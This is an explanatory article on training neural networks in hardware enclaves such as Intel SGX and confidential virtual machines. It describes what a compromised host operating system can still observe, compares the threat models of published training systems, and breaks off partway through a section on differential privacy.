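# Training neural networks in hardware enclaves: what a compromised operating system can still learn

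## What does an enclave hide during training, and what is left to the operating system?

A hardware enclave is a region of memory that a processor encrypts and closes off from all other software on the same machine, including the operating system. The best-known version is Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). A hospital that lacks the computers to train a neural network on patient records could rent a server and run the training inside an enclave. Neither the cloud company's staff nor an intruder with full control of the server's operating system should then be able to read the records or the trained network.

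The operating system still decides when the training program runs and which physical memory it gets, and it handles the program's files and messages. Each of these jobs reveals something to whoever controls the operating system. Security researchers call all the software outside the protected region the "host". This includes the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that runs several virtual machines on one computer). They usually assume that an attacker controls all of it. SGX is one kind of trusted execution environment (TEE), the general name for processor features that isolate a program or a virtual machine and encrypt its memory.

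### How SGX protects a program

An application that uses SGX runs the code that handles secrets inside the enclave and the rest of its code outside. *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas, 2016) gives the example of a service that processes medical images. Code in the enclave decrypts the images, processes them and encrypts the results, while code outside receives and stores the encrypted uploads.

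The enclave's code and data occupy 4 KB pages in a reserved part of memory, the enclave page cache. The processor records which enclave owns each page and blocks all access from outside, whatever the software's privileges. According to Intel's overview of SGX, an attempted access returns a dummy "abort page", so host software cannot obtain even the ciphertext this way. Plaintext exists only on the processor chip, in registers and caches. According to the documentation of Gramine, a software layer for running applications in SGX, enclave code can read the memory of the application around it, but that application cannot read the enclave's memory.

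When enclaves need more pages than the page cache holds, the operating system chooses which to evict. It issues an instruction that makes the processor encrypt the chosen page and write it to ordinary memory. Another instruction later brings the page back and decrypts it. The operating system cannot read the evicted page. SGX also protects the page's integrity and freshness, so the operating system cannot alter it or substitute an older copy without detection. But the operating system knows which page it evicted and learns when the program next needs it.

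Execution enters an enclave only through special instructions. A call from the application into the enclave is an ECALL, and a call out from the enclave is an OCALL. Enclave code cannot execute system calls or input and output instructions, so it has to make an OCALL to read a file or send a message, and the host can read the arguments of that call. Intel warns in its developer guide for SGX (2023) that the untrusted side also controls the order of calls into the enclave and may return false results from a call out. An attacker could drop a request to save data to disk and report that the write succeeded.

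When an interrupt forces the enclave to exit, the processor saves the register contents inside the enclave and replaces them with synthetic values before passing control to the operating system. The operating system can observe when the enclave stopped, but not what it was computing.

Attestation is the step that lets a distant data owner rely on any of this. The host loads the enclave's initial code and data, and so knows both. A secret therefore cannot ship with the program and has to arrive later, once the owner has checked what is running. The usual sequence goes as follows:

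1. While the host loads the enclave, the processor computes a 256-bit hash, the measurement, over the code, the initial data, their positions and the page permissions.
2. The data owner sends a random challenge. The enclave generates a key pair and obtains from the processor a report that contains the measurement and is bound to the challenge and the public key.
3. A special enclave supplied by Intel checks the report and signs it.
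4. The owner verifies the signature, compares the measurement with the expected one, and encrypts a data key so that only this enclave can recover it.

The owner must also check who signed the enclave and whether it runs in debug mode, since anyone can modify and re-sign an enclave, and the hardware does not protect a debug enclave's memory. *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (Kisand and Randmets, 2025) adds that a successful attestation establishes the hardware version and its security patch level, provided the owner trusts Intel. Attestation establishes which program is running, but a program with a valid measurement can still leak data through the memory pages it accesses.

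Sealed storage protects a program's state while no enclave exists. The processor erases its memory keys and destroys all enclaves when the machine sleeps or hibernates, so a program must save any state it will need later. It encrypts the state with a key that the processor derives from the chip and from either the enclave's measurement or the identity of its author. A key tied to the measurement lets only the identical program decrypt the file, while a key tied to the author also lets a newer version decrypt it. In both cases, the file can be decrypted only on the same machine unless the developer arranges a transfer through a server. The host stores the sealed file and can delete it or return an older copy.

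### Memory size and where SGX is still sold

Much of the research on training in enclaves was done when protected memory was tiny. *Plinius* (Yuhala, Felber and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that trains image classifiers inside SGX enclaves, and gives the limit of processors at the time as 128 MB, of which enclaves could use 93.5 MB. A larger enclave could still run, but it had to swap pages constantly. ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 25.6 million parameters, needs roughly 102 MB for its parameters alone at four bytes each. Designers responded partly by splitting the work into smaller batches.

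That limit no longer applies to newer servers. In a support article reviewed in June 2026, Intel gives the maximum as 256 MB for processors before its third-generation Xeon Scalable line, and 512 GB per socket, or 1 TB on a two-socket machine, for the current Xeon 6. Many chips support less. Intel's list of supported processors shows 64 or 128 GB for many fourth- and fifth-generation models, 8 GB for some third-generation ones, and at most half a gigabyte for the entry-level Xeon E. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained in 32-bit precision with the common Adam optimiser, would fit on the larger servers, since it needs about 112 GB for parameters, gradients and optimiser state, plus memory for activations.

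Newer processors can protect more memory because they dropped the tree of hashes that the older design kept on the chip. The size of that tree limited the protected memory, but the tree let the processor detect a replay of old memory contents, even by someone with physical access. Kisand and Randmets note that the replacement protects integrity at least against software attacks, but doesn't cover certain hardware attacks such as replay. The newer encryption is also deterministic, so the same value at the same address produces the same ciphertext, and an attacker who can observe encrypted memory can tell when a value recurs at an address.

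Intel introduced SGX on its Core processors for personal computers in 2015 and dropped it from them starting with the eleventh generation. Intel still supports it on server processors in the Xeon 6, Scalable, Max, D and E families, and advertises cloud instances and manufacturers' systems that offer it. Xeon Scalable chips from the third generation on use a newer form of attestation, which Intel says makes data centres less dependent on Intel's infrastructure.

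### Confidential virtual machines move the boundary

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine instead of part of one application. The protected virtual machine includes its own operating system, so existing training software can run with little change. That inner operating system manages a program's page tables and file system calls, and the host no longer handles them directly. The host still schedules the virtual processors, allocates physical memory, and usually supplies the virtual disk and network card. Under TDX, it must make its requests through an Intel software module that sits between the hypervisor and the virtual machine. Under SEV-SNP, the processor checks a table of page ownership, which stops the hypervisor from altering or swapping the guest's pages, although on many such machines the hypervisor can read their ciphertext. With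 either technology, the owner must trust far more code than when protecting only part of an application. Kisand and Randmets observe that a typical TDX machine contains the Linux kernel and many ordinary programs, and that no standard file lists every message it can exchange with the outside, as the interface definition of an SGX enclave does. They also note that TDX provides no sealing. Remote attestation is still available and covers the virtual machine.

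### One training step and the secrets it creates

*Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments*, a survey by Duy, Noh and colleagues (2021), lists the data, the model and the program that trains it as assets worth protecting, along with by-products of the computation that can reveal the other three. Training produces many by-products because it repeats one short cycle thousands or millions of times. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the network a little after each small batch of examples.

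1. The program reads a batch. It makes an OCALL, the host fetches an encrypted block from disk, and the enclave decrypts it into training records and their labels. Yuhala and colleagues cite a cost of up to 13,100 processor cycles for crossing the enclave boundary, a good reason to fetch data in large blocks.
2. In the forward pass each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b and applies a simple function σ, giving a = σ(Wx + b). The results are the activations, and each layer's activations are the next layer's input. The program keeps them for use in step 4.
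3. It compares the final output with the label and computes the loss, a single number that measures the error.
4. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which gives the change in each parameter that the batch calls for. For one example, the gradient of W is the product δxᵀ, where δ is the error signal that reaches the layer.
5. The program updates the parameters θ (all the weights W and vectors b together) by θ ← θ − ηg, where g is the gradient averaged over the batch and η is a small step size. Most training also uses an optimiser with a memory. With momentum, for example, the program keeps a running sum v ← μv + g, where μ sets how fast old gradients fade, and subtracts ηv instead. This running sum is the optimiser state. Adam keeps two such numbers for every parameter.
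6. From time to time the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which a stopped run can resume.

Step 4 shows why a gradient needs as much protection as the data. In the first layer, x is the training record itself, so the gradient for a single example consists of scaled copies of that record. Optimiser state accumulates past gradients, so it should be protected too.

The table assumes the simplest case, a single SGX enclave that trains on the processor and encrypts everything it writes out. "Pages touched" means the addresses of 4 KB pages. The operating system cannot learn the exact address within a page from the page tables, but it can get finer detail from shared caches.

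| Secret or by-product | Where it lives | Contents open to the host | What else the host can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | Disk, then enclave memory | Ciphertext on disk | File sizes, order and timing of reads, pages touched |
| Labels | Usually the same files, then enclave memory | Ciphertext on disk | As for records |
| Activations | Enclave memory, within one step | None, or ciphertext after page eviction | Pages touched, buffer sizes, time per layer |
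| Gradients | Enclave memory; also the network if several machines train together | None, or ciphertext after eviction or sending | Pages touched, message sizes and timing |
| Optimiser state | Enclave memory and checkpoints | Ciphertext after eviction or saving | Pages touched, total size |
| Parameters | Enclave memory and checkpoints | Ciphertext after eviction or saving | Pages touched, total size, and from it a rough parameter count |
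| Checkpoint file | Disk | Ciphertext | Size, time and frequency of writes |
| Architecture and settings | Enclave program or a configuration file | Plaintext if loaded with the enclave, ciphertext if sent after attestation | Number and size of layers, through memory use and timing |

Plaintext appears only in the last row, and some designers accept this. Yuhala and colleagues treat the architecture, the number of layers and the batch size as public, which would not suit a company whose architecture is a trade secret.

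An entry in the last column is not necessarily a leak, because an address is informative only if it depends on a secret. Ordinary matrix multiplication touches the same memory in the same order whatever the numbers are, so a host that watches it learns the dimensions of the matrices and little about their contents. But a program that looks up a word in a table touches a memory location that depends on the word.

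### The jobs the host keeps

- The operating system schedules the enclave's threads. It can time each phase of training and choose which other programs share the processor's caches.
- It maintains the page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical ones. By withdrawing a page it can force a fault at the next access, a technique known as a controlled channel.
- It controls interrupts. An attacker can stop the enclave as often as desired, in the extreme case after every instruction, which is called single-stepping.
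- It stores the files, and knows the name of each, its size, and which parts the program reads and when.
- It carries the network traffic, and knows where each message goes, how large it is and when it leaves. It can also delay or discard messages.

The hardware cannot take over these jobs, because something has to divide up a shared computer's resources. Costan and Devadas describe SGX as compatible with the traditional arrangement, in which the kernel and hypervisor manage those resources. An enclave that could block interrupts might occupy a processor core forever, and one that could hold on to its memory might leave too little for other customers. Cloud companies depend on being able to take resources back. Training jobs usually have low priority, and Yuhala and colleagues describe operators killing them automatically when services with human users need the capacity. This is one reason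 training programs save checkpoints.

File systems and the drivers for disks and network cards are large, and moving them into the enclave would bring back much of the code that SGX was built to exclude. It also would not help much, because encrypted messages still travel over a wire outside the processor, where an observer can see their size and when they are sent.

An operator could hide much of what page tables and scheduling reveal by giving an enclave fixed memory and its own processor core. The operator could then no longer move capacity between customers.

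### What Intel leaves to the developer

Intel does not promise to close these channels. Its overview describes SGX as "not designed to handle side channel attacks or reverse engineering". A side channel leaks information through the way a computation runs rather than through its output. Intel writes in its developer guide, "It is the enclave developer's responsibility to address side-channel attack concerns." It also acknowledges there that an attacker with access to the platform can see which pages the enclave executes or accesses. Costan and Devadas wrote in 2016 that the limits in SGX's guarantees meant a security-conscious developer could not in good conscience rely on its first version for secure remote computation.

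Intel's remedy for the page problem is to arrange sensitive code and data so that each block lies within a single page. This can work for a short cryptographic routine, where the secret is a key of a few dozen bytes, but neural networks are too large. A page holds 1,024 weights at four bytes each. The first layer of a very small classifier for handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and 128 neurons, has 100,352 weights and fills 98 pages, and the backward pass needs another 98 for the gradient. The guide also recommends cryptographic code that resists side channels, which protects the keys but not the training arithmetic. The developer of a training enclave therefore has to determine which memory accesses and running times depend on secret values, in both the machine learning library and any new code.

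## What do protected training schemes assume about the attacker, and how do the assumptions shape them?

Intel leaves defending against side channels to developers, so anyone who builds a training system on enclaves has to decide which attacks to defend against. Designers record this decision in a threat model, a statement of what the system protects, what the attacker can do and which attacks are out of scope. The threat models of seven training systems published between 2018 and 2026 differ a good deal.

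Three of the systems bring together parties who do not trust one another. *Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a service where customers supply the data and the provider designs and trains the network using methods it keeps secret. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes a system where several contributors pool encrypted records on one server. *Citadel* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) adds a company that owns the model and wants to hide it from the contributors.

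To increase speed, *DarKnight* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2020) passes most of the arithmetic to a graphics processor (GPU) outside the enclave. Plinius (Yuhala and colleagues) keeps encrypted copies of the model so that an interrupted job can resume. *OLIVE* (Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) puts an enclave on the server in federated learning, where participants train on their own machines and send parameter updates for the server to combine. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) trains networks with layers of up to hundreds of thousands of neurons in a TDX virtual machine instead of an SGX enclave.

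| System | What it protects | What the attacker can do | What the attacker may know | Attacks left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiron, Hunt and colleagues | Training data, later queries and answers | Control the whole platform and write some of the code in the enclave | The sandbox and standard training software; that enclaves are exchanging messages | Denial of service; page, cache and timing channels; outsiders querying the model |
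| CalTrain, Gu and colleagues | Contributors' records; the model's first layers | Run the server; some contributors submit poisoned data | Labels; the model's later layers | Side channels; outside attacks on the training platform |
| DarKnight, Hashemi and colleagues | Training inputs; correctness of the GPU's results | Use root access to the machine, GPU included | All parameters | Theft of the model; side channels |
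| Citadel, Zhang and colleagues | Each owner's data; the model's design, weights and training method | Control the cloud's operating system and hypervisor; data owners may collude | The code that handles the data | Side channels, rollback, denial of service; data extraction by the model owner |
| Plinius, Yuhala and colleagues | Parameters, training data and their saved copies | Control all software and touch the hardware, short of opening the processor | Architecture, batch size, type of data | Side channels, denial of service |
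| OLIVE, Kato and colleagues | Participants' training data | Run the server by the rules and observe memory accesses | The combined model after every round; representative test data | Denial of service, poisoning |
| TENNOR, Qu and colleagues | Parameters and input values | Control the host and observe accesses to pages and cache lines | Number and positions of non-zero inputs | Power, timing, rollback, denial of service |

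### Malicious hosts and honest-but-curious ones

*Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) describes an honest-but-curious attacker as one who carries out the training without changing the results but looks for private information along the way. A malicious attacker may also depart from the procedure. On an enclave server, this could mean forcing page faults, returning false results from a call, restoring an old file or starting a second copy of the enclave. The attacker usually assumed for a TEE controls the operating system, and is therefore malicious in this sense.

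A threat model can apply the two terms to different parties. Zhang and colleagues designed Citadel for a cloud they distrust entirely, but they assume that the data owners and the model owner are honest but curious, because none of them has an incentive to hinder the training. Citadel therefore needs no defence against a data owner that submits false records. Gu and colleagues expect some contributors to submit false records, through malice or carelessness. After training, their system, CalTrain, computes a one-way fingerprint of every example and links it to the contributor. If the model later makes a suspicious mistake, investigators can use the fingerprints to find the examples behind it and ask their contributors to hand them over.

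Kato and colleagues call their server semi-honest, or honest-but-curious, but let it observe the enclave's memory accesses. One way to observe them is to inject page faults, which requires a tampered operating system. Kato and colleagues acknowledge that several side-channel attacks need malicious system software, and they class a server that runs such software as malicious. They use "semi-honest" to mean that the server follows the learning procedure, and a reader who took it to mean an untampered operating system would underestimate what the server can see. Because the server is assumed to combine the updates as agreed and not try to spoil the model, OLIVE can be designed mainly to hide memory accesses while the updates are added up.

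The distinction also matters when part of the computation runs outside the enclave. Hashemi and colleagues assume that the attacker may falsify the GPU's results, so DarKnight includes a redundant computation that exposes changes larger than rounding error. CalTrain also runs its later layers outside the enclave, but Gu and colleagues do not list a server that returns false values among their attackers.

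### Who may know the model

DarKnight allows the attacker to know the model's parameters, so a GPU outside the enclave can hold them and only the inputs need to be hidden. The enclave mixes the inputs with one another and with random noise before sending them out. This does not protect a company whose model is a trade secret. Exposing the parameters can also expose gradients. Under the plain update rule θ ← θ − ηg, anyone who holds two successive copies of the parameters can subtract the later from the earlier and divide by the known factor η to get the batch's average gradient g. Hashemi and colleagues prove a limit on what the blinded inputs reveal about the originals, but that limit does not include what an observer learns from the changing parameters.

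Kato and colleagues also assume the attacker sees the model after every round. They reason that the server has to check the model's quality and that an attacker could join as a participant anyway. Subtracting successive models here yields only the combined update of everyone in the round, and OLIVE is meant to keep the individual updates private.

CalTrain keeps the model's first layers in the enclave with the training data and runs the rest outside, where faster hardware is available. The enclave sends out activations and receives error signals in return. When training ends, each contributor receives the whole model, with the first layers encrypted under that contributor's own key.

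To decide where to cut the network, Gu and colleagues turn each layer's activations into images and show them to a second, already trained classifier. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far its class probabilities for an activation image are from its probabilities for the original picture. If the divergence is at least as large as that between the original's probabilities and a uniform guess over all classes, they conclude that the activations no longer help an attacker. This test shows only that one classifier fails to recognise the picture. It does not measure how well an attacker could reconstruct pictures from the activations with a network trained for that purpose.

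The contributors also release their labels. In a set of medical scans, the label may be the diagnosis, which is often the most sensitive part of the record.

### When the data owner cannot inspect the code

Attestation helps a data owner only if the owner, or someone the owner trusts, has examined the attested program. Duy and colleagues point out that the provider of a machine learning service wants to hide its program, but the customer has to inspect the program to be sure it does not steal the data.

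Hunt and colleagues resolve the conflict by treating the provider's code as hostile and confining it. They use a sandbox from earlier work, which Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Ryoan*, designed for untrusted programs that process secret data. The sandbox checks a program before loading it and handles all the program's dealings with the outside. Inside each Chiron enclave are the sandbox, the provider's code within it, and a standard training toolchain made up of the Theano library and a C compiler. The customer has to trust the sandbox and the toolchain, both of which are public, and never sees the provider's code. Training goes as follows:

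1. The provider starts several training enclaves and a parameter server, an enclave that holds the shared copy of the model. The host could start extra copies and divert messages to them, so the parameter server sends every training enclave the same random number. The customer attests each enclave and compares the numbers before sending any data. The parameter server, for its part, checks that every enclave has the same customer.
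2. The provider's code loads into the sandbox. At this stage it may use the network and the disk, for instance to fetch the provider's latest settings. Once it asks for the customer's data, the sandbox cuts off both.
3. The code examines the data, chooses a type of model and its settings, and passes a description to Theano. Theano generates and compiles the training program outside the sandbox. The provider's code may not produce machine code of its own, because it could use that to escape.
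4. The provider's code prepares batches and requests training steps. It may inspect the loss and the gradients to decide when to stop.
5. Chiron encrypts the finished model with the customer's key. The provider can store the model and run it in another enclave, but only the customer can query it. Each query carries a hash of the expected model, so the host cannot substitute an older one.

The training enclaves must exchange parameters over a network that the host can watch. If they did so after every training step, the provider's code could send signals to the host by working faster or slower. Chiron therefore sends messages of fixed size at fixed intervals. As a result, enclaves often work with outdated parameters. On CIFAR, a set of small images in ten classes, Hunt and colleagues trained with eight enclaves on one machine and reached 88.28% accuracy when messages followed the training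 steps. When the enclaves instead exchanged parameters at fixed intervals equal to the average step time, accuracy fell to 81.09%. Tripling the rate raised it to 86.66%.

The running times are estimates, because Chiron needs a second version of SGX that no public processor offered at the time. Hunt and colleagues counted how often the program would leave the enclave and added 3 to 4 microseconds for each exit. They estimated that Chiron was 4 to 20% slower than ordinary training on CIFAR, before they fixed the message rate. They also trained on part of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 16 enclaves. The text gives a 16% slowdown for this test, but the table lists 38.85 hours for Chiron and 39.83 for ordinary training, so the figure is unclear. Accuracy fell from 55.12% to 52.41%.

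Chiron's sandbox blocks only software interfaces, so hostile code inside it can still send a message by touching one of two agreed memory pages while the provider's operating system watches which one it touches. Researchers call this a covert channel because the sender leaks on purpose. Over many hours of training, it could leak whole records. Leaving page channels out of the threat model therefore weakens Chiron's protection more than that of Plinius, whose designers assume that the enclave's code is correct and can leak only by accident. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge the risk and hope that hardware vendors will reduce it.

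The usual software defense is to make the training algorithm oblivious, meaning that its memory accesses do not depend on the data. Chiron cannot use this defense because a customer would have to read the code to confirm that it is oblivious, and Chiron is designed to keep part of that code secret.

Another reason Zhang and colleagues consider a sandbox insufficient is that hostile code could compress the customer's data and send it out through a permitted exit in a form nobody would recognise. They conclude that data owners must inspect any code that handles their data. Citadel therefore runs that code in enclaves whose programs the data owners can read. The code that updates the model stays secret in a separate enclave, which receives only masked or combined results.

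The objection is stronger for Citadel than for Chiron. Citadel gives the finished model to its owner, who could have designed it to memorise the training data, while Chiron keeps the finished model from the provider. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk in Citadel and suggest either sending the model straight to another enclave or having a neutral body inspect it.

### Do architecture and hyperparameters reveal anything about the data?

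Yuhala and colleagues make the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings such as the batch size, which training does not adjust) public because, they argue, these leak nothing about the parameters or the training data. Plinius can therefore read the configuration file outside the enclave, which helps keep the trusted part of the program down to 15,900 of its 28,450 lines.

The claim is true if someone fixes the settings without looking at the data, because such a choice carries no information about the data. Even then, the settings may describe the dataset in general terms, since the number of outputs, for example, usually equals the number of classes.

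The claim is false if the settings depend on the data. When a program examines the records and then picks one of n configurations, an observer who learns the choice can gain up to log₂ n bits of information about the records, or 10 bits for 1,024 configurations. If the program is honest, most of this information would concern the dataset as a whole, such as whether it is large enough to support a deeper network. A hostile program could use just one of these bits to reveal whether a particular patient is in the data.

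Yuhala and colleagues cite Chiron as one of three papers supporting their claim, but Chiron's design contradicts that claim. It lets the provider's code choose the model after examining the customer's data. Hunt and colleagues replaced gcc, the usual C compiler, because it writes files that would reveal information about the model to the host. They also list the number of training steps and the total training time among the channels that their prototype leaves open, and estimate that such channels can leak dozens of bits. Their CIFAR setting of 60 passes through 50,000 images, in batches of 128, takes about 23,400 steps on a single machine. A program that could stop after any step could leak about 14 bits. Rounding the training time up to one of a few standard lengths would reduce the leak.

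A public architecture can also help an attacker who obtains other information about the model. Mo and colleagues note that nearly all attacks that reconstruct training data require inside knowledge of the model, usually its parameters or gradients. An attacker who already knows the layers and the batch size has less left to find out. A designer who wants to publish these settings could choose them using public data and fix the number of training steps in advance.

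### Leaving side channels out, or letting them in

Chiron, CalTrain, DarKnight, Citadel and Plinius all exclude side-channel attacks from their threat models. Plinius and Citadel justify this by pointing to existing defences, while CalTrain assumes that someone has already checked the enclave's code for resistance to such attacks. The exclusion frees designers to work on other problems, and Plinius focuses mostly on encrypting the saved state and restoring it quickly after a crash.

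A defence against side channels can be hard to add afterwards because it may require a different training algorithm. Very wide layers are slow to compute, so a common shortcut is sparsification, which here means computing only the neurons likely to respond strongly to a given input. The program then accesses different memory for different inputs. Qu and colleagues assume the host can observe accesses down to the cache line, the block in which a processor moves data, which typically holds 64 bytes, or 16 weights. That assumption ruled out ordinary sparsification, so they reorganised training to make the accesses independent of the input values. If they had excluded side channels, as Plinius does, ordinary sparsification would have satisfied their threat model.

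TENNOR still leaves the number and positions of the non-zero inputs public. If each input position stands for a word and its value is the number of times that word occurs in a document, the host could learn which words the document contains, though not their counts. Qu and colleagues describe an additional first stage that processes every position, zero or not, and report that it would add at most 0.07% to the time per batch, so a user with sensitive documents has little reason to omit it. Their guarantee applies to the algorithm but not to the compiled program, because a compiler's optimisations may introduce new memory accesses that depend on the data.

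### Why the same attacker does not mean the same protection

Describing the operating system as malicious tells readers which software the attacker controls. A security claim also has to specify which secrets it covers, what the attacker can observe and which facts are treated as public. Two schemes that both assume a malicious operating system can differ on all three.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients' scans, with their diagnoses as labels, and an intruder has taken over the server's operating system. With Plinius, the intruder finds only ciphertext on the disk, and the enclave detects any change to the saved model. Plinius offers no guarantee against an intruder who forces page faults and records them. TENNOR is designed to protect against an intruder who records memory accesses, but its threat model excludes one who restores an old copy of the saved state. DarKnight hides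 the scans, but the intruder may read the whole model. CalTrain keeps the scans and the model's first layers in the enclave but leaves the diagnoses outside it.

Short summaries of these systems can omit such differences. In a table of earlier work, Mo and colleagues list Chiron as protecting against model poisoning and all the confidentiality attacks they consider. Chiron's threat model, however, excludes page and timing channels. It also assumes that the provider may skip the training or deliver an inaccurate model, which the customer is expected to detect by testing the model on held-out data.

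## What can the operating system learn from disks, checkpoints and network traffic?

Everything an enclave saves or sends passes through the host. Most designs protect this data with authenticated encryption, commonly AES-GCM. The enclave encrypts each piece of data with a secret key and an initialisation vector, a number it should use only once. It then computes a short tag from the key and the ciphertext and attaches it. The host cannot read the data, and if it alters a single bit, the tag no longer matches.

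However, the ciphertext is exactly as long as the original, so the host can determine the length of every piece to the byte, in addition to the time and order of each read and write. It can also detect when the enclave rereads a piece, because the stored ciphertext is the same.

### Files, logs and messages

A hospital might encrypt each patient's record separately. The training program shuffles the records before every pass, but the host knows which ones make up each batch because it fetches them from disk. If the records are scans of equal size, the host learns only their positions in the file. Written notes vary in length, which the host can also see, and a long note may indicate a complicated illness. If the host also handled each contributor's upload to a pooled dataset, it can tell whose records are in use. The program can prevent these leaks by padding records to a common length, reading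 large blocks in a fixed order and shuffling inside the enclave.

In a confidential virtual machine, the guest operating system can encrypt the disk, but the encryption code may leak information. *SEV-Step* (2023) demonstrates a cache attack on Linux's disk encryption inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. The attack exploits code written for computers whose owners control the operating system.

The pages that SGX swaps out are all the same size, so only their identity and timing can tell the host anything.

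Logs and checkpoints can leak information through their timing. Many training programs save a checkpoint only when accuracy on held-out data improves, so the host can see when the model got better. A plain-text log of the loss shows the same thing in more detail. Encrypting the log hides the numbers, but the host can still distinguish a long error message about a malformed record from short routine lines. Writing entries of fixed length at fixed steps would hide differences in both length and timing.

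When several machines train together and exchange full gradients, the messages have the same size whatever the batch contains. If the machines send only the largest entries or compress the gradient, the size can vary with the data. The timing of messages can also reveal information. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that the security firm NCC Group found a timing channel in a relay of that service, which runs finished models for users. Under certain conditions, an attacker could use the channel to identify users. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users adds noise.

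### Plinius and its encrypted copy of the model

Plinius, the SGX training system designed to survive interruptions, keeps its checkpoints in persistent memory. This hardware sits beside ordinary memory and is almost as fast, but retains its contents without power. Yuhala and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. The owner sends the program and the encrypted dataset to the server, attests the enclave and gives it the keys over a secure channel.
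2. Code outside the enclave makes the persistent memory available to the program and reads the dataset from disk. The enclave copies the encrypted data into persistent memory, where it stays for the rest of the run.
3. The enclave looks for a saved model. If it finds one, it decrypts the parameters layer by layer and continues from the saved iteration number. Otherwise it reserves space for a new copy.
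4. In each iteration, the enclave decrypts one batch and trains on it. It then encrypts the parameters and writes them to the saved copy, which Yuhala and colleagues call a mirror.
5. The persistent memory library keeps a second copy from the previous consistent state. If the machine crashes halfway through a write, the library restores that copy.

Every encryption uses a new random initialisation vector, so the host cannot tell from the ciphertext whether a layer's parameters changed. The vectors and tags take up 140 bytes per layer. The enclave accesses persistent memory with ordinary processor instructions, so the kernel doesn't handle a file request for every batch. But the kernel controls the page tables for that memory and can use them to observe which parts the program reads.

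No server in October 2020 supported both SGX and Intel's Optane persistent memory, so Yuhala and colleagues tested Plinius on two machines. The first had real SGX and used ordinary memory to imitate persistent memory. For models up to 78 MB, Plinius saved 3.5 times as fast as a program writing checkpoints to a solid-state drive, and restored 2.5 times as fast. Larger models overflowed the enclave's protected memory, and Plinius then saved and restored only 1.7 times as fast. The second machine had real Optane but simulated SGX, and on it Plinius saved 3.2 times as fast and restored 3.7 times as fast. Neither test measured the speed of a machine with both.

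Yuhala and colleagues also killed and restarted a 500-iteration training run nine times. The loss followed nearly the same curve as in an uninterrupted run. Without saved parameters, the program had to start over after each crash and needed more than 1,000 iterations in total. Decrypting the batches made each iteration take about 1.2 times as long.

Intel announced in July 2022 that it was winding down its Optane business, so Plinius depends on a discontinued product. The scheme could write its encrypted copies to a solid-state drive instead, but would lose much of its speed.

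### Why a valid checkpoint may be an old one

In a rollback attack, a host that cannot forge a checkpoint supplies an old, genuine one instead. It might stop a run at step 20,000, restart the enclave and supply the file from step 10,000. The enclave accepts the file because the key is right and the tag matches. A matching tag shows that someone with the key produced the ciphertext, but not that it is the latest. Putting the step number inside the encrypted file does not help, because a restarted enclave has no record of a later number to compare it with.

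Plinius promises confidentiality and integrity for the saved model, but its threat model does not mention freshness. The published pseudocode for restoring a model does not check whether the copy is old, and it leaves the iteration number unencrypted and without an authentication tag. The program may make checks that the pseudocode omits, but if it works the same way, a host could raise the number to the limit to end training early, or lower it to cause extra iterations. The host could perhaps also combine layers saved at different times, because the enclave encrypts each layer separately and nothing in the pseudocode links them.

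To detect rollback, the enclave needs a record that the host cannot return to an earlier state. One option is a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that can only increase. The enclave increases the counter at each save and includes the new value in the encrypted checkpoint. After a restart, it rejects any file whose value doesn't match. The program must also handle a crash between increasing the counter and saving the checkpoint, which can cause a mismatch even when nobody has tampered with the files.

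*Anchor* (Stavrakakis, Giantsidi and colleagues, 2024) describes a library for storing data securely in persistent memory. According to the paper, SGX's own counters are slow, so the library doesn't wait for a counter increase to finish. It adds an entry to a log, starts the increase, stores the data and tells the client when to expect the new value to be secure. Until then, a rollback could presumably undo the write. After a crash, the enclave checks the tags and counter values of the log entries before it applies them. In a test that used ordinary memory to imitate persistent memory, this took about 3 seconds for 138 MB of log and 4 seconds for 224 MB.

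Other designs use outside witnesses. The simplest is the data owner, who could keep the latest counter value and confirm it at each restart, but would have to be available whenever the job crashed. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google system that uses a group of TEEs instead. People's devices encrypt their data so that only a program called the ledger can release the keys. Each upload carries a policy listing which programs may process it and how many times each may do so. The ledger keeps its private key and its record of past uses in the same memory, so a host that restarts it to erase the record also destroys the key. Several copies of the ledger run on different machines and agree on every change, so that the ledger can survive ordinary failures.

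Eichner and colleagues warn that a program short of memory can make new rollback attacks possible if it moves data into sealed files. SGX checks the freshness of the pages it swaps out itself, but not of files a program writes.

Even a perfect freshness check can't stop the host from making a program repeat the steps since its last checkpoint. If the program saves every 1,000 steps, the host can kill it at step 999, restore the newest checkpoint and make it run the same steps again, any number of times. The check passes each time because the checkpoint is never out of date. To prevent this, a system must count restarts as well as saves, or limit how often the program may use the data, as the ledger does.

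### What an attacker gains by repeating a step

None of these sources demonstrates a replay attack on neural network training, so the following is inferred from how training works. A host that repeats a step with the same parameters and batch can average out errors in its timing or memory traces. It can also rerun the step with a different batch and compare the traces.

Replay can also weaken the encryption. Some programs use a counter as the initialisation vector. If the host rolls back the counter, the enclave encrypts two different messages with the same key and vector. Anyone who takes the exclusive-or of the two ciphertexts then gets the exclusive-or of the two messages. Random vectors, which Plinius uses, avoid this.

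The consequences are worse when training relies on differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to limit what a result reveals about any one person. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means the result would have been almost as likely if one person's data had been different. In the usual training method, the program shrinks each example's gradient to a length of at most C, sums the gradients in the batch and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum. The guarantee assumes that the program releases a fixed number of these noisy sums.

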